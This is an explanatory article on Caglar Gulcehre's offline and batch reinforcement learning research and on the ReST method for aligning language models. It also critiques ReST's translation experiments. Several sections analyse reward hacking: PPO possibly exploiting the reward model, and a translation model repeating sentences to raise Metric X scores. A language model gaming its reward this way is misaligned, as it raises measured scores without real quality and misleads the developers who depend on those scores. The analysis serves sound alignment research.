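# Caglar Gulcehre's case for offline and batch reinforcement learning in aligning language models

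## Learning from stored data: Gulcehre's offline RL research, 2020 to 2022

Caglar Gulcehre is a machine learning researcher who leads the CLAIRE lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to his web page, he earned his doctorate under Yoshua Bengio at MILA in Montreal and joined DeepMind in 2017, where he worked as a staff research scientist on topics including offline reinforcement learning.

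Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding good results instead of showing it correct answers. Developers of language models use it for alignment, which here means bringing a model's outputs closer to what people want. In 2023 Gulcehre and 13 co-authors proposed an alignment method called Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which trains a model repeatedly on stored batches of its own outputs, whereas the usual methods keep generating new ones. From 2020 onwards Gulcehre had worked with DeepMind colleagues on agents that learn to play games and move simulated bodies from recorded data alone, and the problems they encountered explain much of ReST's design.

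### Policies, rewards and three ways to get data

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. For a game-playing agent, the input is the state of the game and the output is an action. For a language model, the input is the prompt plus the text so far, and the output is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward is a number that measures how well the policy did, such as points in an Atari game, or 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of a match.

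Language has no built-in score for reinforcement learning (RL) to raise, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies one. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People judge a sample of outputs, a network called a reward model learns from those judgements to score any output with one number, and RL then adjusts the policy to raise the score.

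Many RL methods also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in that state, written Q(s, a). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value depends on the policy being followed, just as the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one.

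The simplest way to learn a policy from recorded data is behaviour cloning (BC), supervised training to imitate the outputs in a dataset. It needs no rewards or value estimates. For a language model, BC is next-token training on example texts.

RL methods differ in where their data comes from, and the whole of Gulcehre's later case turns on this difference.

| Regime | Source of the training data | Main drawback |
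|---|---|---|
| Online RL | The policy keeps producing new outputs as it changes | Sampling and scoring continue throughout training |
| Offline RL, or batch RL | A fixed, stored dataset | The policy cannot test anything that the dataset lacks |
| Growing-batch RL | The latest policy adds a batch, training runs offline on the stored data, and the cycle repeats | Between batches the policy drifts away from the one that produced the data |

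Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most used in early RLHF, belongs in the top row. It needs more compute as the policy and reward model grow, since both have to run again on every fresh sample. Offline RL trains only on off-policy data, meaning outputs from a policy other than the one being trained. The data in growing-batch RL is also off-policy, but less so.

Offline learning originally appealed to researchers partly because of cost and safety. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), which Gulcehre co-wrote with Wang, Novikov and colleagues, gives both as reasons for learning from large recorded datasets. For example, it would be risky to let a half-trained policy experiment on a power plant, but the policy could learn from the logs the plant already produces every day.

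### How a missing action corrupts the values

Suppose a dataset records many visits to some state, and the best action anyone took there is worth 1.0. Another action was available, but nobody took it. The network has to output a value for every action, and it outputs 1.5 for this one. The true value might be 0.2, but the data holds no evidence either way.

Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values, trains the value of each step towards the target

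r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. If the reward on the way is zero and γ is 0.9, the target for the step before our state comes to 1.35, where the logged actions support only 0.9. One step further back it is 1.215 where it should be 0.81. Researchers call this practice of building one estimate on another bootstrapping, and it carries the mistake back into states that the dataset covers well.

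An online agent would soon try the action valued at 1.5, receive 0.2 and revise its estimate. Overestimation can even help such an agent by prompting exploration. An offline agent cannot try the action, so it cannot correct its estimate this way. This problem is usually called extrapolation error, and Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) prove in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that it can be much worse than a fixed bias.

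Their proof uses a toy problem in which the network assigns the value w to every action in one state and βw to every action in the next. This path has no reward, so the correct value of w is 0. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second, so training moves w towards γβw. With γ = 0.9 and β = 2, the target is always 1.8 times the current w, and any positive w grows without limit. This happens even though the dataset includes every step of the optimal path, so recording good behaviour does not by itself prevent divergence. The proof establishes only that divergence can happen, and they note that it does not show how often.

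### RL Unplugged

In 2020 researchers had no common benchmark for offline RL. Papers used different datasets and test procedures, and some left out rival methods because their authors could not get them to work. In *RL Unplugged* (2020), Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues released shared datasets for 46 Atari games, with 250 million recorded transitions per game, and for 20 tasks in which simulated bodies balance, walk, run or handle objects.

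Researchers commonly train many versions of a policy with different settings, run them all in the game and report the best. It is easy to miss that this relies on online interaction, which offline RL is meant to avoid. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore tuned their settings on nine Atari games and kept those settings fixed for the other 37. Plain deep Q-learning did respectably on the nine but much worse on the 37.

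The baseline results varied by task. On Atari, which has a small set of actions, behavior cloning (BC) did poorly, and three of the RL methods at least matched the best policy in the data. On the hardest control tasks, such as making a humanoid with 21 controllable dimensions run, BC was among the best methods tested, and no offline method reached the level of online training. The methods that beat BC on Atari lost that advantage when the action space grew.

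*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it a fundamental issue that all of the benchmark's recorded behaviour comes from agents trained online. Real logs mostly come from people. The StarCraft work would answer that objection.

### Improving the policy only once

Regularized Behavior Value Estimation (R-BVE), the method of the 2021 paper, tackles overestimation by giving up most of the optimisation. During training it replaces the Q-learning target with

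r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the dataset records as coming next. The maximum has gone. In the example above, the target for the earlier step is 0.9 whatever the network makes of the unlogged action. What the network learns this way is the value function of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. Only at deployment does the agent try to do better than that policy, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. That is a single step of policy improvement, where ordinary Q-learning performs many, each resting on the last one's errors.

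The single step still has a hole in it, since at deployment the agent would pick the action valued at 1.5. So Gulcehre and colleagues add a ranking term to the training loss. For each logged action a it penalises every other action aᵢ by

max(Q(s, aᵢ) − Q(s, a) + ν, 0)²,

with a small margin ν. At ν = 0.05 the example incurs a penalty of 0.55², about 0.30, and training pushes the two values back towards the right order. A weight that rises exponentially with the success of the episode keeps the term from simply favouring whatever the dataset contains most of.

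Gulcehre and his co-authors prove that one step of policy improvement yields an optimal policy under fairly strict conditions: deterministic moves, episodes of finite length, only two possible final rewards, exact values, and a behaviour policy with some chance of success from every state where success is possible. Outside those conditions, one step may fall short. In one of their grid worlds, a random policy scores −9.5, one step of improvement raises the score to 42.16, and the optimum is 42.36.

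On the 37 held-out Atari games, where 100 stands for the best policy in the data, R-BVE had a median score of 109.1. Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning designed to curb overestimation, scored 83.1, and BC scored 50.8. Q-learning with the ranking term added reached 108.2, so with data this plentiful almost all of the gain came from the ranking term and very little from improving the policy only once. Improving only once helped more on smaller versions of the datasets, where Q-learning's overestimates became severe, even with the ranking term, and its scores fell further than those of R-BVE.

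They also tested the method in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes that the agent sees only from its own viewpoint. In a level about collecting objects, R-BVE scored 31.4, against 19.8 for R2D2 (a Q-learning agent with a memory) and 1.8 for BC. In a maze level, the scores were 14.1, 2.7 and 0.1. R-BVE clearly beat the other offline methods, but the online agents whose training runs supplied the data had peaked at 64.5 and 48.8, so R-BVE reached about half of their peak score in the first level and under a third in the second.

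In the same year, a separate group at New York University found support for the central idea. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues found that one constrained step of policy improvement beat the published results of repeated improvement on a large part of D4RL, another offline benchmark.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. In *StarCraft II Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2021), including Gulcehre, turned the game's public archive of human matches into an offline benchmark. They reported that variants with behaviour value estimation and a single improvement step worked best, winning over 90% of games against earlier DeepMind agents trained by behaviour cloning. The detailed numbers come from the extended version,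 *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023).

The dataset holds about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22% of the rankings, or more than 30 years of play in total. At each step, an agent chooses an action type, the units to carry it out, a target and the time until its next move. This gives roughly 10²⁶ possible actions per step, compared with 18 in Atari, so no dataset could cover more than a small fraction of them.

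Offline Q-learning collapsed. Even when Mathieu and colleagues simplified the task by having it learn values only for the action type, it won 0% of its games against the game's "very hard" built-in opponent, and the standard fixes from online RL made no difference. R-BVE, Gulcehre's own method, trained stably and won about 83 to 84%, which was not a significant improvement on BC.

| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the built-in opponent |
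|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1380 | 88% |
| Behaviour cloning, then fine-tuning on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| MuZero Supervised, with search during play | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar Final, with online training | 2968 | 100% |

The method that worked kept the principle but did not estimate action values. The offline actor-critic agent starts from the BC policy and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than a value function predicted. This function estimates only V(s), the value of each state, and there are far fewer states than state-action pairs. It is trained to estimate these values for the human players and then frozen. When it was instead updated to follow the improving policy, the win rate rose for a while and then deteriorated.

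Under the usual Elo formula, the actor-critic agent's 168-point lead over BC means it would win about 72% of their games. The gap to online training is much larger. But AlphaStar Final also had separate networks for each of the game's three races and several orders of magnitude more computing power, so its rating is more a ceiling than a fair comparison.

### The limits of the dataset and of learned values

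Two lessons from these years reappear in 2023. One is that the dataset limits the policy in ways that go beyond its average quality. For one DeepMind Lab level, Gulcehre and colleagues recorded an expert agent, then recorded it again with a quarter of its actions replaced by random ones. Trained on the clean recordings, BC scored 28.0 and R-BVE 17.1. On the noisy ones, BC fell to 17.5 and R-BVE rose to 25.6, though with wide error margins. Mistakes in the data hurt a method that imitates, but a method that learns values needs some of them to estimate the value of the alternatives.

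Training only on the best data can hurt performance. In StarCraft, BC on the full 2.8 million recorded episodes (two per game, one from each side) beat the built-in opponent 84% of the time. Training only on wins by very strong players, about 32,000 episodes, lowered that to 51%. Training on everything first and then fine-tuning on about 22,000 top-level wins raised it to 89%. ReST later used a similar approach, with a reward model to select the better examples. Gulcehre and colleagues cite the R-BVE paper on how offline learning depends on its dataset, and they address this by letting the policy add to the data.

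The other lesson is that learned action values are fragile, and they become more fragile as the number of actions grows. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so the number of possible sentences is enormous. When the ReST team compared training losses on translation, simply imitating high-scoring outputs worked better than the more elaborate offline RL losses.

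## The 2023 argument and how it shaped ReST

A language model can always generate another output, and a reward model can score it without a human rater, whereas an agent learning StarCraft from recorded matches cannot play new ones to fill gaps in its data. Offline training is therefore optional for language models, and the case for it has to rest on how much compute new samples take and how they affect the policy. Gulcehre and colleagues made that case in the 2023 ReST paper and built the method around it.

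### The argument

Gulcehre and colleagues argue that online RLHF takes a lot of compute because it constantly samples and scores new outputs. They add that online methods are prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving quality. Offline RL avoids the constant sampling and scoring, and they consider it less prone to reward hacking, but it may gain little over supervised learning if the dataset is poor.

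ReST uses growing-batch RL, with long periods of offline training between batches of new data. If this works, it keeps most of offline RL's computational efficiency, and the original dataset no longer limits how much the model can improve.

Later measurements support the premise that generating samples takes up much of the time in online training. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected measurements of online training in which each update waits for its samples. Generating the samples took roughly 70% of the time in one study, 85% in another, and over 90% where outputs were long. In their own smaller runs, it took 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. Reasoning models produce much longer outputs than ReST's translation models, which were limited to 128 tokens, so the share in ReST's setting may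 well have been lower.

The premise about reward hacking is weaker. Gulcehre and colleagues base it on the dataset being fixed. The likely mechanism is that an offline policy can exploit only the reward-model errors already in the batch, while an online policy keeps finding new ones. But each new batch lets the policy find more errors, and they acknowledge that the risk of overfitting to the reward model grows with every round of sampling.

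They list four advantages over other RLHF methods, and each corresponds to a design choice.

| Claimed advantage | Design choice behind it |
|---|---|
| Much less computation than online RL | Several rounds of training reuse one batch of samples and scores |
| Quality not capped by the original dataset | Each new batch comes from the latest, improved policy |
| Data that people can easily inspect for reward hacking | Sampling and scoring finish before training begins |
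| Simplicity and stability, with few hyperparameters (settings the developer must choose) | The usual training loss is plain imitation of the outputs that pass a filter |

### The algorithm

ReST starts from a policy trained by behaviour cloning on inputs x paired with human outputs y. In translation, x is a source sentence and y is its reference translation.

In the Grow step, the policy generates many outputs for each input, and the reward model gives each one a score R(x, y). The developer stores the samples and scores with the original pairs. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. They found that this often produced a broad range of scores, so that better samples could be selected in the next step.

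The Improve step begins with a filter:

F(x, y; τ) = 1 if R(x, y) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Training then minimises

J(θ) = E[F(x, y; τ) · L(x, y; θ)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, the average runs over the stored data, and L is the loss on a single example. Any offline RL loss can serve as L. The usual choice is the behaviour cloning loss,

L = −Σ log π_θ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x),

which falls as the policy π_θ gives each token of the stored output a higher probability. An output below the threshold τ contributes nothing, and an output above it counts in full, however far above it is.

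The first threshold has to exceed the average reward in the batch. Training continues while the reward on held-out inputs improves, then the threshold rises and training resumes from the resulting policy. In the experiments, each Improve step ran for 500,000 gradient updates, and the team kept the checkpoint with the best reward-model score. A higher threshold leaves data that is better but scarcer, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, so the learning rate (the size of each update) falls as the threshold rises. Only the policy from the last Improve step generates the next batch.

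ReST keeps the human-written pairs in the training mixture because drifting too far from them could lead to model collapse, a degradation seen in models trained on generated text. However, these pairs go through the same filter as the generated ones. A reference translation that scores 0.75 drops out once the threshold reaches 0.8, so how well the human-written pairs limit drift depends on how highly the reward model scores them.

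### Ten translations, three rounds of training

Suppose the policy translates one sentence ten times and the translations score 0.25, 0.42, 0.55, 0.64, 0.72, 0.76, 0.83, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96.

| Threshold | Translations kept | Their mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.94 |

ReST can use the same ten scored translations for three rounds of training, whereas drawing ten new ones for each round would require thirty. This saves only sampling and scoring, since ReST still performs every gradient update in all three rounds. The saving is large when generating and labelling data takes far more resources than further supervised training on existing data. Russo (2026) says in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this is often true.

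The figure of thirty applies to a method that never reuses a sample, but PPO does reuse them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to make several passes over each batch, and its best-known version limits how much the policy gains from moving away from the one that produced the data. ReST also reuses samples, but to a greater degree, with 500,000 updates at each threshold before any new sampling.

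The lower thresholds in the first two rounds matter because real models overfit when they have only a few examples. The StarCraft agents trained only on top players' wins had the same problem. A model that could fit its data perfectly would gain nothing from those two rounds, since all three rounds filter the same ten translations and training at 0.9 straight away would give it the same final target.

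### Stability and the number of settings

Discarding the low scorers also helps keep training stable. Training can raise the log probability of a good output only to 0, where the output is certain, but it can lower the log probability of a bad output without limit, so a loss that rewards lowering it has no natural stopping point. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) names ReST among the methods that avoid this problem by keeping only positive examples. However, the model then learns nothing from the four rejected translations, whether they are very poor (0.25) or just miss the cutoff (0.64).

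Gulcehre and colleagues claim that ReST has few hyperparameters, but the developer still has to choose the number of Grow and Improve steps, the number of samples per input and the schedule of thresholds. In additional experiments, they found that the thresholds and the number of Improve steps greatly influenced final performance, and that the right number of steps varied between datasets.

### How long the training resembles online RL

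Online methods such as PPO follow an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Write θ′ for the parameters that generated the batch. Leaving the human data aside, an Improve step moves the policy in the direction

E[F(x, y; τ) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)], with y drawn from π_θ′.

At the first update, θ equals θ′, so this is exactly the policy gradient for the probability of clearing the threshold. Russo proves the equivalent result, up to a scaling factor, for imitating successful outputs in general. Gulcehre and colleagues claim only that the two are similar while θ ≈ θ′.

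After that they differ. Suppose the policy that produced the batch had a 10% chance of generating a good translation, and training has raised it to 30%. Fresh samples would now contain that translation three times as often, but the stored batch still has it at the old rate. An online method that reused the batch could correct for this by tripling the translation's weight, a technique called importance weighting, but ReST does not.

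How much this matters is debatable. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that when rewards are sparse, fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. Adding importance weights tightens the bound and can improve results, which suggests that the uncorrected version loses some performance. In Russo's view, however, the stored successes define a fixed target, the old policy's behaviour given that it succeeded, and further training fits that target more closely. The samples therefore do not go stale, because they are not meant to describe the current policy.

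Some theory also supports waiting between rounds of sampling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a related procedure that weights samples by reward instead of filtering them. For a bandit problem, a single choice among K actions with no prompt, they prove that training reaches the optimal policy no matter how many updates separate one round of sampling from the next, as long as sampling never stops permanently.

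They also found that learning can be faster when the policy is sampled less often. If there are K actions and the starting policy gives the best one only a small probability x, sampling afresh at every update takes at least on the order of x^−(K−1) updates, while sampling at a well-chosen interval takes on the order of x^−1 log(1/x). With three actions and x = 0.01, these come to 10,000 and about 460, ignoring constant factors. The online learner is slow because it first shifts towards the second-best action, which offers the quickest immediate gain, and then almost never samples the best one.

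These proofs assume unlimited samples, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for real language models. ReST's experiments also stopped after one or two Grow steps, whereas the theorem assumes endless resampling. So although the drift away from the policy gradient is not a flaw in itself, nobody has shown that it is harmless at ReST's scale.

### What the improvement guarantee covers

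Gulcehre and colleagues say that rising thresholds ensure policy improvement. If every output kept by the filter scores above the old average, a policy that reproduces those outputs must also average above it. In the example, perfectly imitating the six translations that score above 0.7 would raise the mean from 0.693 to 0.845.

In practice, the trained policy only approximates the filtered data. Russo shows that if its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its chance of success in text generation can differ from the ideal by up to √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of ten percentage points. Because Δ is summed over the whole output, that excess is only 0.0005 per token in a 40-token translation. This is a worst case, and choosing checkpoints by their held-out reward offers some practical protection, but the theory alone guarantees little when the fit is imperfect.

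A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only the reward model's score. While developing ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that repeating the sentence in a translation occasionally raised its score, whatever its original quality. If the translation at 0.96 owes its score to such a repetition, the flawed translation makes up one sixth of the training data at a threshold of 0.7, a quarter at 0.8 and half at 0.9. Stricter filtering concentrates training on the error, and the guarantee still holds because the score goes up.

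Russo's analysis of thresholds shows a similar effect. He simulates a choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine average 0.5, with results clustered near 0 and 1, and the other reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold selects the reliable option and works better than weighting by the plain reward. A very high threshold favours options that occasionally get lucky, so the true average falls. The ReST paper mentions this risk but dismisses it because text generation is deterministic, in that adding a given token to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence. This rules out luck in the environment, but errors in the reward model can still have the same effect.

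Because the whole scored batch exists before training starts, someone can sort it by score, notice a repeated sentence with a high score, and correct the reward model or remove the example. Developers can also save samples from an online run, but the policy has usually learned from them by the time anyone reads them. Gulcehre and colleagues checked the reward model on hand-made cases, such as shuffled and repeated sentences, but did not measure how often inspecting a batch catches a problem. Their largest batch held 890 million samples, so people could have read only a tiny fraction of it.

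### How far new batches lift the limit

The claim that the original dataset no longer caps quality is true in the sense that the policy can write translations better than the references, and the filter can select them. But the filter can select only translations that the policy has already produced. If an excellent translation has a one-in-a-million chance under the current policy, only about one in 10,000 sets of a hundred samples will include it. Another Grow step helps only if training has meanwhile made that translation more likely.

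Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, in an idealised process, repeatedly shifting a policy towards its successful actions converges to the best policy among the actions that the initial policy had some chance of taking. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so in theory this restriction excludes almost nothing, but with finite batches it excludes a great deal. What the starting model is likely to generate then replaces the dataset as the practical limit.

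### Expert iteration and RAFT

Expert iteration, an older method, uses search to improve on the policy's first guesses. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a slow "expert" plays the board game Hex by looking ahead through possible moves, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate it. The network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. ReST also alternates between producing better data and imitating it, but it does not plan ahead. It improves only by selecting among finished outputs, which makes it simpler but limits it to what ordinary sampling produces. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest adding tree search to the Grow step as future work.

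*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), published in April, four months before ReST, is much closer. For each prompt, the model generates K responses, the reward model picks the best, and the model fine-tunes on those responses before sampling again. With the ten translations above, RAFT would keep only the one at 0.96, train once and generate ten more. Three rounds would take thirty samples, but each round's samples would come from the latest policy. RAFT also ranks the outputs for each prompt separately, so a hard sentence whose best translation scores 0.65 still contributes an example, whereas ReST with a single threshold of 0.7 would drop it. The ReST team tried a separate threshold for each sentence and got broadly similar results.

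Gulcehre and colleagues call RAFT concurrent work and treat it as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a fixed cut-off in the ranking. Most of the argument for ReST is already in the RAFT paper. Dong and colleagues claim that RAFT is more stable than PPO, has few hyperparameters, and allows the selected samples to be monitored to guard against reward hacking. They also point out that it needs less memory, because PPO typically keeps four models loaded (the policy, a reference copy, the reward model and a value network), whereas RAFT's separate stages need only one at a time. ReST adds the repeated use of each batch under rising thresholds, and its distinctive claim is that this reuse is beneficial.

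### The argument in Gulcehre's lectures

Gulcehre continued to make this case in his teaching at EPFL. In his 2024 *Human-AI Alignment* slides, he presents ReST as an offline RL algorithm that does "not rely on online interactions" and calls it simple, fast and efficient. The quoted description strictly applies only to the training between Grow steps, since each Grow step samples from the current policy.

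In their 2025 slides for *Alignment and RL for LLMs*, Gulcehre and Volkan Cevher repeat three of the paper's four advantages almost word for word: lower computation than online RL, freedom from the limits of the original dataset, and easy inspection, to which they add the chance to intervene. They call the Improve step "very similar to filtered BC" and list offline RL losses among the things that did not work, describing them as "not necessary". They attribute the difficulty of learning values for language to the large number of actions and the sparse rewards, among other things. The part of offline RL they still recommend is its way of handling data, with plain imitation as the learning method.

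## What the translation experiments showed

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on one task, machine translation, because it offered strong baselines, an established evaluation method and reward models that already worked fairly well. ReST clearly raised the reward, and human raters preferred its translations to those of the supervised model. The evidence on how much compute ReST uses and on reward hacking is weaker.

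### Three datasets and one reward model

The team used two public benchmarks and an internal Google dataset, each with a different language pair. The policies were small Transformers, the network design behind most language models, and could only translate.

| Dataset | Languages | Policy | Translations per sentence | Samples in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | "Tiny" Transformer | 100 | 16 million |
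| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | Similar to Transformer-base | 25 | 890 million |
| Web Domain | English to Chinese | Similar to Transformer-big | 1,000 | 3 million |

The reward model, Metric X, scores a translation against the source sentence, without a human reference translation. A model that relies on references favours translations that resemble them, even where the reference is wrong. Gulcehre and colleagues wanted to find translations better than the references. They acknowledge that a reference-free model is easier to fool.

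In their 2025 slides, Gulcehre and Cevher report that the team trained reward models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and that the models improved consistently with size. A collaborator entered Metric X, the team's reward model, in a 2022 competition for translation metrics, where it came first. The organisers judged each metric by its correlation with human ratings (Rei, Mathur and colleagues, 2022, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*). So Metric X was about as good a reward model as any available for translation at the time.

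### Reward scores and the comparison with PPO

Each Improve step raised the average reward on held-out sentences in all three datasets. A second Grow step, followed by more Improve steps, added 5.3 points out of 100 on IWSLT and 0.8 on Web Domain. The team compared ReST with PPO only on IWSLT, which had the smallest model.

| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 | 16 million |
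| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve step | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

(The 16 million listed for the supervised model is puzzling, since that model trains only on the human-written pairs.)

Training on the whole unfiltered batch gained one point, and four Improve steps on the same batch gained another 5.9. PPO drew 50% more samples than ReST but ended 6.2 points lower, so ReST used its samples much more efficiently in this experiment. Some of ReST's gain came simply from stricter selection, since a higher threshold also helped substantially in additional runs with a single Improve step.

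ReST's better use of samples does not show that it needed less compute or time overall. Gulcehre and colleagues report neither total compute nor running time, and nobody else published a measurement that would settle the question. At 500,000 gradient updates per Improve step, the 77.8 result took two million updates after the initial supervised training. The PPO setup came from *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022), where training stopped after at most 200,000 steps. If the ReST team kept that limit, which they do not say, ReST made ten times as many updates as PPO. ReST may still have needed less compute overall, because a reward model with at least a billion parameters had to score every output of a much smaller translation model.

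PPO was also a fairly weak baseline. Across nine translation tasks, Donato and colleagues measured an average BLEU score (which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation) of 25.9 for supervised models, 26.4 for PPO and 27.8 for MAD, their own online method. They traced most of the difference to what each translation's reward is compared with. Their PPO used the average reward over a batch of different sentences. Translations of a hard sentence mostly fall below that average, so training made even the good ones less likely. MAD instead compared translations of the same sentence with each other. ReST beat one PPO setup on one small model, and DeepMind already had a stronger online method in MAD.

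### The fall in PPO's BLEU score

PPO's BLEU score on the IWSLT validation set dropped by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues interpret the drop as potential reward hacking. They conclude that ReST has a lower "alignment tax", the loss on other measures that often comes with aligning a model.

BLEU is a crude measure of translation quality. A translation can improve while sharing fewer words with its reference, and the full title of the competition paper by Rei and colleagues includes the words "Stop Using BLEU". But a drop of 8 points is large, and optimising a learned metric does not have to lower BLEU by anything like that much. When Donato and colleagues used MAD to optimise BLEURT, another learned metric, on the same language pair, BLEU was 29.5, only 0.6 below the supervised model.

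It is less clear that PPO was hacking the reward. A policy that exploits a reward model should end up with a high reward, and PPO's was only 0.7 above the supervised model's. If both figures come from the same checkpoint, PPO lost a great deal of BLEU and gained almost no reward, which looks more like a breakdown in training than reward hacking. Donato and colleagues had also found that their PPO runs consistently ended in catastrophic drops in performance. The result therefore supports the claim about reward hacking less well than the claim that ReST is more stable than this version of PPO.

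### Human raters preferred one Grow step

All the rewards above come from the same model that selected the training data, so the human evaluation matters more. Raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the supervised model by a significant margin. The raters did not compare ReST with PPO.

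Human raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model. The reward kept rising with a second Grow step, but human ratings were highest after one. This weakens the case for growing the batch at all, because new batches raised the limit on the reward without a matching improvement in how people rated the translations.

Gulcehre and colleagues explain this as overfitting to the reward model. Metric X learned from human ratings of particular translations, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. They also found that its scores varied widely for translations that people rated 3 or lower, perhaps because its training data consisted mostly of good translations. This is a problem for a method based on filtering, because a strict threshold also selects bad translations that score high by accident.

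Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. As a policy optimised a proxy, its gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

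R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls from there.

ReST's filter works much like best-of-n, so training on stored samples does not prevent the policy from overoptimizing the reward model. Gao and colleagues even found that PPO reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. A single batch does limit how far the policy moves from where it started. A policy that perfectly imitates the top 10% of its own samples has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the original policy. Repeating this with a fresh batch from the new policy doubles the divergence to 4.6, which amounts to imitating the top 1% of the original samples. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation shows why a second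 Grow step could move the policy beyond the range where the reward model is reliable.

### Would retraining the reward model have helped?

As future work, Gulcehre and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest policy's outputs. Others have since tested similar remedies with online RL.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO and retrained the reward model before each one. This reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, and most of the improvement came within three rounds. The best results came from keeping all the preference data and restarting the policy from the supervised model each round. When they continued from the latest policy, the policy could not recover from early overoptimisation. ReST also continues from its latest policy, so retraining the reward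 model might not have been enough to fix its second Grow step.

Translation models have the same problem. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for film and video subtitles that picked the better translation 99.5% of the time. A policy trained against it with online RL still added text that wasn't in the source and did worse than one trained with supervised learning. Alternating updates to the reward model and the policy improved the results, but Li and colleagues also had to train the reward model to predict BLEU to keep the process stable.

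Some faults, such as Metric X's occasional reward for repeated sentences, may need a different fix. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that MetricX-24, a later model in the series, gave good scores to translations that repeated themselves, added content or were in the wrong language. To address this, they added separate checks on the output language and on whether the words in the source and translation correspond.

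How much more human data would help is another matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no real gain. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 lifts it by about 12%, ignoring constants. But the theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen without any information about which outputs are good. Rating the latest policy's outputs, as Gulcehre and colleagues suggested, targets the region where the reward model has to be accurate, so it could do better than the formula implies.

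### Plain imitation against the offline RL losses

Given Gulcehre's earlier research, one might have expected a learned value function to work best in the Improve step. The team tried three alternatives to plain behaviour cloning (BC):

- Offline actor-critic, the method that had worked best in the StarCraft research.
- GOLD, an earlier off-policy method for text generation.
- B-VMPO, which combines a value function with a penalty for moving away from the BC policy.

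All the offline RL losses tested beat the supervised model on reward, but behavioral cloning (BC) on the filtered samples scored highest. On WMT, BC stayed ahead of GOLD for every number of Improve steps tested.

Methods based on action values did worse. Q-learning with a single step of policy improvement, the approach of Gulcehre's 2021 paper, produced policies worse than the supervised model, even when training started from that model. Decision transformers, which learn to produce an output for a requested level of reward, brought no notable gain either.

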